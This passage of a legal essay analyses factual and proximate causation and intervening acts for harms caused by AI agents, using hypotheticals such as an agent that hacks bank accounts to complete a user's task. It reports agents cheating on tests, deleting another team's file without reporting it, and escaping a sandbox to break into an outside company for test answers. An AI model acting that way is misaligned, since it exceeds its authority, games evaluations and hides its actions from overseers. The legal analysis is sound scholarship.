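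This deals with preemption but runs into a problem that Fumerton and Kress had predicted. An account of causes that relies on causal laws is, in their words, "nearly tantamount to defining causation as causation". The objection is serious as philosophy but matters much less for deciding cases, and they allow that the test could still be useful to anyone willing to take causal sufficiency as given. Structural equations, such as those used earlier for the bank and grid cases, face a similar objection. Halpern replies that the equations describe what would happen if someone intervened, not what caused a particular event. For example, engineers can establish by experiment that a certain command shuts down a live grid without knowing who blacked out the city.

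Fumerton and Kress also raise an objection about chance, which is a harder problem for AI cases. Someone plants a bomb with a radioactive trigger that will probably not go off for centuries, but it goes off after five minutes. Planting it was obviously a cause of the damage. But if radioactive decay is truly random, no set of earlier conditions guaranteed the explosion, so the planting belongs to no sufficient set. The but-for test correctly counts the planting as a cause, but if someone else has also planted an ordinary bomb set to explode ten minutes later, planting the first bomb fails both tests.

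The same problem arises with AI systems, since their outputs vary between runs. If Brown's request leads to a theft in only 12% of runs, the request and the system's design are not sufficient for theft. The obvious fix is to count the random draw as another condition. This is reasonable for most software, because the internal state of a program determines the draw. Halpern similarly puts everything the equations leave out into a background variable. But where the randomness is physical, as in the bomb example, the objection still applies.

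The test also counts a great many things as causes. Fumerton and Kress note that when a switchman fails to pull a lever and two trains collide, the accident also depends on Bill Gates not watching over the switchman's shoulder. Neither they nor Wright regard this as a serious defect, since other legal rules determine which causes anyone is held responsible for.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

In 2005 Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, published a definition that starts from the but-for test and repairs it. Investigators may change some of the other facts before asking what difference the suspected cause made. In plain words, the conditions are these:

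1. The suspected cause and the harm both happened.
2. There is some arrangement of the side facts, possibly different from the real one, in which changing the suspected cause prevents the harm.
3. With the suspected cause restored, the harm still happens under all or any part of that arrangement. This must hold even if investigators put some or all of the steps between cause and harm back to what they actually were.
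4. The suspected cause contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a match can cause a forest fire, but dropping a match and sneezing can't count as its cause.

When both attacks land together, the attacker meets these conditions. If we switch off the second AI's attack as a side fact, the blackout depends on the attacker alone. The same reasoning applies to the second AI if we switch off the attacker's attack instead.

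The third condition matters when the second attack is late. The equations now need two more variables. Let X be 1 if the attacker's commands shut down a live grid, and let Y be 1 if the second AI's commands do. As before, A and S stand for the two sets of commands and H for the blackout:

X = A

Y = min(S, 1 − X)

H = max(X, Y)

In the actual events A, S, X and H are 1, while Y is 0 because the grid was not live when the second AI's commands reached it. The attacker still qualifies as a cause, by the same argument as before. For the second AI, investigators can satisfy the second condition by setting A to 0, so that the blackout depends on S. But the third condition allows them to return Y to its actual value of 0, and then there is no blackout even though S is 1. The second AI therefore fails the third condition, and only the attacker caused the blackout.

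This result depends on including X and Y. If the equations only include the fact that either attack was enough, the two attacks look identical and both count as causes. Halpern concludes that someone who argues at trial that one shot and not another killed the victim has to point to a fact that would have been different if the other shot had been fatal, such as the side on which the bullet entered. In the grid case, that fact would be the equipment's own record of which command opened the circuit breakers.

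Equations alone can still give misleading results. In another of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides not to poison a cup of coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The equation for survival has the same form as the one for two sufficient attacks, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival even though there was no poison. A refined version of the definition considers only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened. Halpern admits that this gives the modeler a lot of freedom, since a suitable ranking of what is normal can rule out almost any cause.

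### Beckers's compromise

In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, Beckers (2020) writes Wright's test in the same kind of equations, which supplies the definition of "sufficient" that Halpern found missing. A set of conditions is sufficient for a result if the result's equation gives that result whatever values the other variables take. A direct cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, and a cause is anything linked to the harm by an unbroken chain of direct causes. In the late version of the grid case, the chain from A through X to the blackout is unbroken. A chain from the second AI would have to pass through Y = 1, which never happened.

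Stated this way, the plain NESS test has a strange consequence. Suppose the would-be attacker decides to stay home, and the second AI blacks out the city at 2:05. The attacker's restraint left the grid running, and the running grid let the second attack succeed. Because this chain is unbroken, under the test the attacker caused the blackout by staying home. Beckers calls the same result unacceptable in an example with two rock throwers.

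The counterfactual NESS definition prevents this by adding a condition. An act must have led to the harm by some route, and an alternative to the act must be one that would not have led to it by that route or any part of it. Attacking at 2:00 leads to the blackout through X. Staying home leads to it through both X and Y, which is a different route, so the attack is a cause. If the attacker stays home, the actual route runs through X and Y, and attacking would have led to the blackout through part of that route, so staying home is not a cause. An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens required that the alternative not cause the harm by any route, which wrongly implied that the attack was not a cause in cases like this one.

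The result combines the NESS test's use of sufficient sets with the but-for test's requirement that a cause make some difference, though the difference may be only in how the harm came about.

The NESS test can also disagree with the Halpern-Pearl definition. Beckers shows this with a symbolic example, which we can illustrate with the grid. Suppose the second AI has stolen a password and posted it online. The attacker can break in with that password or through an unpatched server, and chooses the server, so nobody uses the password. Under the original Halpern-Pearl definition, posting the password was still a cause of the blackout, because if the attacker had chosen the password route, the blackout would have depended on the posting. The refined version avoids this result only if someone judges the password route less normal than the server route. Under either NESS definition, the posting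 was not a cause, because it belongs to no sufficient set that actually existed.

The table compares the verdicts, assuming that the equations for the late attack include X and Y.

| Account | Attacks land together | Second attack five minutes late | Password posted but never used |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither attack is a cause | Neither, apart from the five minutes | Not a cause |
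| NESS, as Halpern reads it | Both | Both | Not a cause |
| NESS, as Wright and Beckers read it | Both | Attacker only | Not a cause |
| Halpern-Pearl, original version | Both | Attacker only | Cause |
| Counterfactual NESS | Both | Attacker only | Not a cause |

The three more exact accounts agree on both versions of the grid case. In practice, the choice among them matters less than whether anyone recorded which commands cut the power.

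### The case for keeping the but-for test

Some lawyers would rather keep the but-for test and accept its results. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility*, the judge James Edelman argues that causation means only necessity. If the outcome would have happened anyway, the event didn't cause it. A court that takes this view and still wants to hold the grid attacker liable must find a reason other than causation. This has the merit of making the policy choice explicit, but it also requires the court to say that neither attack caused the blackout, even though each reached the equipment and shut it down.

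Another defense is to describe the harm in more detail. Fumerton and Kress consider a man who dies from a bullet and a poison that take effect at the same instant. He would have died even without the bullet, but not bleeding, so the bullet caused that particular death. But a passerby's gravity also changed the bullet's path very slightly, so by this reasoning the passerby was a cause too. The idea works well when used modestly in the late version of the grid case, since the attacker plainly caused the loss of power between 2:00 and 2:05.

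The but-for test is adequate for most cases with several causes, and Garmisa (2021) reports that Massachusetts's highest court decided to keep it for most of them. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and academics, publishes influential summaries of American law. A draft of one of these, the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, explains that a defendant's act only has to be one of the causes, so the presence of others is no reason to abandon the test. The but-for test is enough for the bank case, and it needs a supplement only when several causes were each sufficient to produce the harm.

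### Section 27 of the Restatement

Section 27 of the Third Restatement is that supplement. If several acts occur and each alone would have been a factual cause of the physical harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause. *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes* (Kohn, 2022) describes the standard example, *Anderson v. Minneapolis*, decided in Minnesota in 1920. Sparks from a railway engine started a fire, which merged with another of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. The railway was liable even though the other fire alone would have done all the damage.

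Under this rule, both attacks in the grid case are factual causes if they hit at the same time. The words "at the same time" matter because an attack that arrives at 2:05 could not have caused the harm that began at 2:00.

The previous Restatement covered only forces that were "actively operating". Wright gives the example of a chain built to hold 200 pounds. Bob lets a link rust until it can hold only 150, and Carol hangs 220 pounds on it. The rust was enough to break the chain under a proper load, and Carol's load was enough to break a sound chain. But rust is not an active force, so the old wording covered neither person's conduct. Harms involving AI will often follow this pattern, with one party neglecting a safeguard and another overloading the system. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics now generally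 accept the NESS analysis, and that courts increasingly accept it once they know of it.

Sometimes a victim can avoid the problem by suing someone earlier in the causal chain. If both AI systems in the grid case ran on the same model, and proper testing would have led its developer to fix whatever made them both willing to attack, that testing would have prevented the blackout. In that case, the developer's carelessness passes the ordinary but-for test, although neither attack does.

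### When the second attack is nobody's wrong

An AI system has no legal duties to breach, so its attack counts as a wrong only if some person or company behind it was at fault or is otherwise legally answerable. If the second AI's developer skipped safety tests, or its deployer gave it access it didn't need, their carelessness is a wrongful cause of the blackout. If everyone took reasonable care, like the makers of the Law Commission's household robot, the second attack resembles the fire of unknown origin in *Anderson*, and lawyers would call it an innocent cause. The human attacker can then argue that the city would have lost power anyway through nobody's fault, so damages would leave the victims better off than they would have been without the human's attack.

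Kohn gives a close human parallel. A nursing home carelessly fails to provide its staff with protective equipment, and they expose a bedridden resident to COVID-19. Another resident, whose brain injury leaves her unable to understand the risk, also exposes the bedridden resident, who dies. If an innocent second cause defeats the claim, the home escapes liability by pointing to the woman with the brain injury. When Kohn wrote, the American Law Institute was debating whether to adopt that rule.

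Applied to AI, the rule would perversely give the attacker a better defense the more careful the second AI's developer had been. In court, the attacker would argue that the developer's safety testing was thorough, while the victims would look for flaws in it.

Section 27 establishes only that the attacker was a cause. Another part of the Restatement covers damages, and Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, examines a 2022 draft of that part. To apply the draft to the grid case, suppose a dairy loses $10,000 of milk for each minute without power, and power returns at 3:40 whichever attack cut it. The outage lasts 100 minutes, so the dairy loses $1 million.

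| | Second AI's attack was someone's wrong | Second AI's attack was nobody's wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks at 2:00 | Attacker and the other wrongdoer are liable for all or part of the $1 million | The draft takes no position |
| Second attack at 2:05 | Attacker owes $1 million | Attacker owes $50,000, for the first five minutes |

The draft takes no position on cases where a wrongful and an innocent cause act together, which an autonomous AI is likely to produce. Sebok explains that two principles conflict in such cases. A wrongdoer should repair the consequences of the wrong, but shouldn't have to compensate people for what nature would have done to them anyway. The institute considered these principles equally strong and declined to choose between them. Sebok finds this inconsistent with the draft's rules for simultaneous wrongs and for a later natural event, but doesn't claim to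 know the right answer.

Sebok also doubts the rules for causes that come one after the other. Someone carelessly ends the career of a basketball player who has five years left on a contract worth $1 million a year. A year later, just before the trial, a second event occurs that would have ended the player's career anyway. The first wrongdoer owes $1 million if the second event is natural, but $5 million if it is a doctor's malpractice. Sebok sees no reason for the difference, but there is at least one. The doctor owes nothing for a career that was already over, so if the first wrongdoer's liability also stopped after a year, nobody would pay for the other four.

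Sebok would prefer to change the rule about natural events, at least in some cases. If someone negligently makes a woman infertile, and a disease would have done the same a year later, the draft would compensate her for only one year. Sebok thinks the wrongdoer should pay for the lifelong loss. That reasoning would make the grid attacker liable for the full $1 million even if the later attack was nobody's fault. Wright's *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability* treats the argument that the victim is no worse off as a possible limit on liability that does not affect the finding of causation.

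Kohn suggests that few modern cases apply *Anderson* because investigators can now usually tell which of two causes came first. With AI systems they may be able to tell to the millisecond, and liability under the draft's rules would then depend on tiny differences in timing. If a blameless AI's commands shut down the grid a millisecond before the attacker's arrived, the attacker did not cause the shutdown and owes nothing. If the AI's commands arrived a millisecond after the attacker's, the attacker owes the dairy about 17 cents. Proof that the second AI's developer had been careless would raise that to $1 million.

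## Proximate cause: how broadly an AI's behavior must be foreseen

Under the but-for and NESS tests, far more people count as causes of a harm than any court would hold liable. If Henry Brown tried the AI system only because a friend recommended it, the recommendation was a cause of the theft at Zonda National Bank, and so was whatever led the friend to the system. William Prosser, who wrote a leading American textbook on injury law, illustrated this with an adapted line from Milton, in which Eve's trespass "was cause of all our woe" (reprinted in Owen 2009). Proximate cause is the legal doctrine that limits which of the harms a person factually caused they are liable for.

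American courts state this limit in two ways. Under the foreseeability version, the injury must be of the same general nature as a risk that was foreseeable from the defendant's conduct (Abungu 2026, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*). Under the risk standard, from section 29 of the Third Restatement, liability is limited to "harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious", meaning legally wrongful (quoted in Garmisa 2021, *Court splits on rescue doctrine*). The US Supreme Court mentioned both versions in 2014 and said that the limit excludes harm that is "mere fortuity" (quoted in H2O, *Scope of the Risk*).

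Suppose a company lets an untested agent pay its bills, which is careless because the agent might pay the wrong people or the wrong amounts. One night the agent pays a supplier correctly, but hours before the staff would have. The supplier's driver therefore sets out early and is injured when a falling tree hits the van. The company's carelessness was a factual cause of the injury, but the company isn't liable under either version, because the risk of a falling tree isn't part of what made using an untested agent careless.

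The two versions usually agree, because the harms that make conduct careless are the ones a careful person would have foreseen. The Iowa Supreme Court moved the state from the first to the second in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009). Wind had blown a trampoline from a yard onto a gravel road, where a motorist came upon it, lost control and crashed. The trial judge dismissed the claim against the trampoline's owners, and the Supreme Court reversed. The Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Iowa Supreme Court Adopts “Risk Standard” For Determining Proximate Cause* points out that juries must still judge how foreseeable the risk was. But they now start from the range of harms that the conduct risked.

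### Why the Restatement dropped the phrase

The Third Restatement uses "scope of liability" instead of "proximate cause", and H2O summarizes two of the reasons. First, the issue is whether the defendant should answer for the harm, not whether the defendant caused it. Second, "proximate" means nearest, but the liable party's act is often not the nearest to the harm. In the bank case, the nearest act is the AI system's, and the system can't be liable.

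Stapleton's *Factual Causation* describes how American courts used the terms inconsistently, some treating proximate cause as part of "legal cause" and others treating legal cause as part of proximate cause. Stapleton's more serious objection is that any act has endless consequences, and deciding where liability stops is a value judgment. If judges call it a question of causation, they can present the answer as a fact and leave out their reasons. The American Law Institute accepted this argument, but many courts and most writers on AI still use the term "proximate cause".

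### One careless act, several risks

Careless conduct usually risks more than one kind of harm, and some of those harms may be very unlikely. Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, describes two ways of treating the unlikely ones. Both start from a formula by the American judge Learned Hand, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden is less than the probability of the harm times its size:

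B < P × L

Suppose that testing an agent would cost its developer $5 million and would prevent three kinds of harm:

| Harm | Probability × size | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted customer files | 10% × $40 million | $4 million |
| Leaked data | 5% × $30 million | $1.5 million |
| Theft from banks | 0.1% × $500 million | $0.5 million |

The expected losses add up to $6 million and the tests cost $5 million, so skipping the tests is careless. The developer skips them, and the agent robs a bank. Under the "array-of-risks" approach, the developer is liable because theft was one of the risks that together made the tests worthwhile. Under the "refocused-breach" approach, the developer is liable only if the risk of theft alone made them worthwhile, and it didn't, because the expected loss from theft was only $0.5 million. Neither of the other two harms would justify the tests alone either,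 so the developer would be careless but not liable for any of the three. That is a good reason to prefer the array-of-risks approach, which Kowert reports is the modern trend.

### The level of description

A harm can be on such a list only if someone could have foreseen it, which depends on how broadly the harm is described. The same event can accurately be described as an AI system hacking hundreds of accounts at Zonda, which nobody foresaw, or as an agent using unlawful means, which anyone who builds agents could have foreseen.

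The table shows how the wording affects whether the theft was foreseeable if Brown is an ordinary member of the public and the events take place in late 2026.

| Description of the event | Foreseeable to the developer? | Foreseeable to Brown? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system did something harmful | Yes | Yes |
| It used unlawful means to carry out its task | Yes | Arguable |
| It broke into other people's computers to carry out its task | Yes | Probably not |
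| It hacked hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank | No | No |

Court rules only partly settle how broadly a harm must be foreseen. The type of harm must be foreseeable, but its extent need not be. The Berkman Klein Center's *Proximate Cause* explains that a careless person is liable for the full injury even if the victim was unusually fragile. The exact way the harm comes about usually need not be foreseeable either. In *Derdiarian v. Felix*, a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a construction site. The car knocked a man into a container of boiling-hot liquid, and he caught fire. The court let a jury decide whether the contractor should have foreseen the accident, because the "precise manner of the event need not be anticipated". Kowert expected this rule to defeat developers who argue that nobody could have predicted exactly what their software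 would do.

These rules require distinguishing the type of harm from the manner in which it happened, and that distinction depends on how one chooses to describe the harm. The Zonda theft was easy to foresee if the type of harm is financial loss and hacking is merely the manner, but much harder to foresee if the type is theft by hacking. Abungu notes that claimants can still lose when the harm came through an unexpected chain of events.

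The Iowa Court of Appeals (2011) faced the same difficulty in a case without any AI. A hired killer abducted and murdered a 13-year-old girl who had got off her school bus at the wrong stop. Her parents sued the bus company, and the trial judge ruled that the murder was outside the risk the company had created. The murder is within that risk if the risk is described as a child coming to harm alone in the wrong place, but not if it is described as a child getting lost. According to the summary by Midpage, a legal research service, the parents won a new trial because reasonable people could differ and a jury therefore had to decide. The law thus leaves the choice of description to the jury without specifying which one is right.

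The risk standard narrows the choice of description, because the description has to match the reason the conduct was wrongful. In the version of the bank case where the developer skipped security tests, the theft is within the risk, because one purpose of the tests was to find out whether the system would do things like this. Brown's position depends on what Brown did wrong, if anything. If a careful user would have checked the plan before the system acted, because unsupervised agents sometimes break rules, then the theft is within that risk too. But if Brown's only mistake was to set no limit on what the system could spend, the risk was a large bill, and the theft is outside it.

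Stapleton cautions that the reason conduct is wrongful clearly determines the scope of liability only in some cases, chiefly failures to warn. If a doctor should have warned of a rare complication and it occurs, it is within the scope of liability however unlikely it was. The same would be true of a break-in by an AI agent if its developer knew that the agent sometimes broke into systems and should have warned users.

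### Lior: alignment failures are foreseeable as a class

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that courts should describe an AI's behavior broadly when deciding whether it was foreseeable. Lior divides AI risks into misuse, malfunctions and alignment failures. Courts can handle misuse and malfunctions with little difficulty. Alignment failures are harder because they are foreseeable as a class, since many experts warn of them, but the particular failure is not.

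Lior gives two reasons for asking whether the class of failure was foreseeable, rather than the particular failure. First, companies know that the alignment problem is inherent in the technology and sell it anyway, so it is fair to hold them to that knowledge. Second, if courts required foresight of the particular failure, companies and users could escape liability by pointing to the alignment problem, and would have less reason to take care. Existing law allows the broad view, since the Restatement leaves the choice to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts.

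The fairness argument is strong against developers but weaker against Brown, who did not release the system and may never have heard of alignment. Lior also goes too far in citing Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and mines the whole Earth for material. If a thought experiment can make catastrophe foreseeable, then every harm from a misaligned system has been foreseeable since Bostrom proposed his, and asking whether a harm was foreseeable serves no purpose.

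### Abungu: change the duty stage and leave the rest to juries

Abungu also argues that developers should not be able to use an AI's unpredictability as an excuse, because it results from their own choices. Engineers specify a machine's inputs and outputs and ignore the rest. The design of a coffee machine, for example, does not cover where the beans come from. AI developers similarly specify a goal and let training find the means, which makes the AI opaque, independent and therefore hard to predict.

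Abungu suggests that developers could have chosen more transparent models, such as simple decision trees. This is unconvincing for agents, because no decision tree could do what Brown's system does. The developer's choice was whether to sell an unpredictable agent at all. Abungu's argument still applies to that choice, because a company that sells a system for its ability to find its own methods has little basis for objecting that it could not foresee which one the system would find.

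Foreseeability can come up at three stages of an American negligence case, and Abungu would change only the first.

| Stage | Issue | Who decides | Abungu's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Did the developer owe the victim any care? | Judge | Treat injuries from misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable |
| Breach | Did the developer take reasonable care? | Usually a jury | No change |
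| Proximate cause | Is this harm close enough to the risk? | Usually a jury | No change |

Judges have disagreed about whether foreseeability belongs at the duty stage since *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, a New York case from 1928. A railroad guard caused a package of fireworks to fall, and the explosion injured a woman some distance away. Benjamin Cardozo's majority opinion held that the railroad owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. The dissenting judge thought that foreseeability belonged under proximate cause. The Third Restatement moves foreseeability from duty to breach (Steenson, 2023).

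States still treat duty differently. Oregon in effect presumes a duty, and Abungu would keep that approach. Iowa and Nebraska presume one but allow exceptions on policy grounds, which Abungu would limit to extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security. New York examines the particular facts, but Abungu would have it use the broad category in the table instead.

Suppose a surgery-scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer could argue that no reasonable developer would have anticipated this error, and might win before a jury heard the case. Under Abungu's rule, the case would go to a jury, which would consider whether the developer had been careful.

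The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from duty. They argue in part that liability for unforeseeable harm won't make anyone more careful, because people can't guard against what they can't anticipate. Abungu replies that such liability may encourage general precautions. This seems right for AI agents, since a developer who can't predict a particular theft can still require approval for payments or restrict what the agent can access.

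The proposal would let more victims take their cases to a jury, but it would not settle how broadly to describe the AI behavior that must be foreseeable. At the proximate cause stage, the developer could still argue to the jury, as it would have to the judge, that nobody could have anticipated this particular error. Abungu believes that juries treat both sides fairly on this question, but the support for this is legal doctrine, not data on verdicts. The proposal also covers only personal injury claims against developers, so it would not help Zonda, which lost money, or anyone suing Brown.

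Yao accepts Lior's point but considers it insufficient. Foreseeing alignment failures in general helps to show that someone owed a duty of care, but it does not divide fault between several parties. In the bank case, "the agent may use unlawful means" could describe a risk that both the developer and Brown should have foreseen, but that would not determine how much of the fault each bears. This limits what Lior's argument can achieve without making it wrong, because proximate cause only determines who is liable at all. Yao would divide the fault by classifying how the person and the agent had worked together.

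### Do published tests make misbehavior foreseeable?

When Lior wrote in 2024, the case for foreseeability rested largely on expert warnings, but there are now measured rates of misbehavior. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines the goal, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

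A developer whose agent cheats in most runs can't plausibly claim surprise when the agent crosses a boundary. Even a cheating rate of 0.8% is not negligible for a widely used product. If each task independently had a 0.8% chance of cheating, a customer who assigned 100 such tasks would have a 55% chance of at least one case. This estimate is rough, because real tasks may lead agents to cheat more or less often than the 25 scenarios do.

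The bigger difficulty is that deleting a colleague's file is very different from robbing a bank. The headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the inference that would connect them. Some evidence supports that inference. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, mentions Anthropic research in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But a cheating rate alone supports only a broad description of the foreseeable behavior, such as "the agent may break rules to finish a task".

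Actual incidents support a narrower one. InternetUA also reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Like the system in the bank case, they broke into an outside company's computers to complete a task. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 user reports of misbehavior, 237 of them involving unauthorized access, although the reports are unverified and an AI classifier sorted them. A developer releasing a capable agent in late 2026 would therefore struggle to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable.

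This evidence counts only against people who should have known of it at the time. A developer that released its system in 2024 could not have read a tracker from 2026, though it might be careless to keep selling the system unchanged after the tracker came out. A company may have to check such figures before choosing an agent for its business, but few people would expect Brown to. A low score can also help a developer, because it suggests the developer took care.

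### Hindsight and the missing limit

Once an AI agent has robbed a bank, it seems obvious in hindsight that agents might do so. Abungu notes that courts try to resist hindsight bias by considering only what the defendant knew or should have known beforehand. One safeguard is to take the description of the AI's behavior from documents written before the harm, such as the developer's test plan or published incident reports. But there are now so many warnings about AI that a claimant can find one to fit almost any event.

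A better check is whether the warning would have led a careful person to take a precaution that might have prevented the harm. A developer warned that "agents sometimes break into systems to finish their tasks" can test for that behavior and restrict what the agent can reach, but "AI may be dangerous" doesn't point to any particular precaution. The description has to be narrow enough to suggest a precaution, but it doesn't have to identify the bank.

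This also partly answers the objection that broad descriptions leave no limit. Owen considers foreseeability so vague that it is "virtually meaningless" for deciding the scope of liability in actual cases. The criticism is fair if courts accept "the AI may do something harmful", which covers any harm an AI might cause. Abungu relies on two limits: the restriction to personal injury and the jury's examination of breach and proximate cause. The second limit is weaker if juries use the same broad description when deciding proximate cause. Even then, the victim would have to prove carelessness and factual causation.

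A broad description of how the agent might misbehave also doesn't make the developer liable for every loss that follows. Suppose the theft forces Zonda to close a branch, the café next door loses its customers, and the café's owner sells a house for less than it is worth. The description "the agent may use unlawful means" covers the theft, but a court would still have to decide whether the owner's loss on the house falls within the risk of theft from a bank.

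## Intervening acts: when a later choice by a person or an AI ends earlier responsibility

If another person's choice, a storm or an AI system's decision comes between a careless act and the resulting harm, and contributes to that harm, lawyers call it an intervening act. An intervening act that ends the earlier party's liability is a superseding act. Lawyers say that a superseding act breaks the chain of causation, which is misleading because the earlier conduct is still a factual cause. If a cleaner loses the key to a client's house and a thief uses it to empty the house, losing the key is a factual cause of the theft whether or not the cleaner has to pay.

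In the bank case, the AI system chose to hack accounts after Brown made the request and the developer decided to skip security tests. If that choice is a superseding cause, neither Brown nor the developer is liable, and Zonda has nobody to sue because it can't sue the system either.

### Hart and Honoré: free, deliberate and informed acts

The best-known principle about intervening acts comes from Hart and Honoré (1959). A later human act breaks the causal link between an earlier party and the harm if the later act was free, deliberate and informed. A cashier who hands over money at gunpoint does not act freely, and a driver who swerves by reflex does not act deliberately. A nurse who injects poison because a pharmacist mislabeled the syringe is not informed, so the pharmacist is responsible for the death. But if the nurse knows what is in the syringe and uses it to kill the patient, the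 nurse's act breaks the link between the pharmacist's mistake and the death.

The principle explains why a shop that sells a kitchen knife isn't responsible for a stabbing. It also has a large exception. A night guard who falls asleep can still be liable for a burglary, even though the burglars acted freely, because keeping them out was the guard's job. Hart and Honoré treated such cases separately, as liability for giving someone an opportunity to do harm.

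The Third Restatement turns this exception into the general rule. Under section 34, when someone else's independent act or a natural force also contributed to the harm, the earlier party is still liable, but only for harms that result from the risks that made the earlier conduct wrongful. Burglary is one of the risks of a guard sleeping on duty, so the guard is liable even though the burglars chose freely to steal. The guard would not be liable if the burglars had instead used the empty building to forge passports, because guards are not hired to prevent forgery.

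### Abrams: tracing responsibility back from the injury

Stapleton regards the limits on liability as value judgments, not facts about causes. Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, defends the older view that proximate cause is about causes, and treats proximity as relative. If one person leaves a knife on a desk and another uses it to stab someone, the first person's influence on the injury runs through the second, so the second is the nearer cause.

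To decide who is liable, Abrams starts from the injury and works back, one cause at a time. The search stops once the court has assigned the parties behind the nearer causes enough liability to give the victim full redress. Earlier parties then escape liability, however close to or distant from the injury they were, because there is none left to assign.

Courts disagree about when a later act should end earlier responsibility, as two of Abrams's examples show. In 2015 Christal McGee was driving at 107 miles per hour while using a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed on photos and videos. She hit Wentworth Maynard's car and severely injured him. The trial court dismissed Maynard's claim against Snapchat, partly because McGee had driven criminally fast and ignored a warning not to use the app while driving. The Georgia Supreme Court revived the claim because a jury could find that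 a careful manufacturer would have foreseen some harm of this kind. One judge dissented, arguing that the court had to give some weight to the fact that the speeding was criminal.

The other example had the opposite outcome. A pump caught fire at a Texaco plant in 1989. After workers had put out the fire, an employee named Sue Allbritton took a shortcut over a wet pipe rack, slipped and fell. The Texas Supreme Court held that the defective pump was too remote from the injury for its manufacturer to be liable.

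In the bank case, Abrams's search reaches the AI system first. A court can't hold the AI system liable, so the search continues to Brown and the developer. Neither is nearer than the other, because causes can be compared by proximity only along a single path, and the developer's failure to test did not contribute to the harm through Brown's request. Abrams's method can explain why the search doesn't stop at the AI system, but choosing between Brown and the developer requires another principle.

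### Can an AI's act ever be superseding?

One short argument would settle every case in which the AI acts last:

1. Only a free act by a responsible agent can end an earlier party's responsibility.
2. AI systems are not responsible agents.
3. Therefore an AI system's act can't end an earlier party's responsibility, and the human behind the system stays answerable.

The table compares the system in the bank case with five more familiar causes.

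| Comparison | Does its act usually end earlier liability? | Where the comparison fails in the bank case |
|---|---|---|
| A tool, such as a drill | No, because a drill makes no choices | The AI system chose the method |
| An animal, such as a dog | No, if its keeper should have expected the behavior | A dog can't take a goal in plain English and plan how to reach it |
| A natural event, such as a flood | Only if it was extraordinary | Nobody designs and sells floods |
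| An employee | No, if the act was part of the job | The victim can sue an employee as well as the employer |
| A stranger | Often, if the act was free, deliberate and informed | The AI system was working on Brown's task |

Floods are a counterexample to the first premise. Abrams discusses extraordinary natural events alongside willful human acts as superseding causes. If a contractor leaves a trench unfenced and an unprecedented flood sweeps a passerby into it, the flood may end the contractor's liability, even though a flood isn't an agent. So an AI system's act can be superseding if it is extraordinary enough, even if the system isn't a responsible agent.

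A narrower premise would avoid this problem: an act by something that is not a responsible agent ends earlier responsibility only if the act was extraordinary. The developer then can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the AI chose to rob the bank, but can still argue that nobody could have expected the robbery. The incidents on record make the second argument weak for a break-in by an AI agent in late 2026.

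The second premise is plainly true of AI systems today if a responsible agent is one that a court can hold liable. It is more open to doubt if "responsible" means capable of free, deliberate and informed action. The system in the bank case compared several ways of making money before picking one, which looks like deliberation, and it could probably have explained that hacking bank accounts is illegal.

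Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, argues that what people call autonomous decision-making by AI is automated model fitting, in which software calculates statistical relationships from data. On this view, AI systems mediate harm that originates in human conduct and don't cause it as agents. This is not a strong argument against treating the system's act as a choice, because a description of brain cells also leaves out choices, and we don't conclude from it that people never choose.

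Kim's practical point is better. AI cases are hard mainly because many people contributed to the harm, and talk of autonomous machines can lead a court to overlook the link between their actions and what the system produced. It can also lead legislators to underestimate how much people could do to prevent such harm.

The second premise is safest when it rests on liability. According to Abrams, an AI system that can't be liable can't absorb responsibility, however intelligent it is. Hart and Honoré's principle is a less secure basis, because their reasons for treating human acts as special could also apply to a machine that chose freely and knew what it was doing. A court that relied on those reasons might let more people escape liability as AI systems became more capable.

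The employee comparison supports the conclusion by another route. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, summarize a proposal by Daniel Gervais, a law professor, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's center for legal informatics. Gervais and Nay point out that the law already attributes intentions to companies, which have no minds, and makes employers answer for their employees. It could likewise attribute an AI system's conduct to a person or company without making the system a legal person. To decide when that conduct should count as intentional, they would look at five factors:

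- how far the system went beyond what a human had directed
- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles
- whether its designers built it to win trust or emotional attachment
- how hard its behavior is to explain
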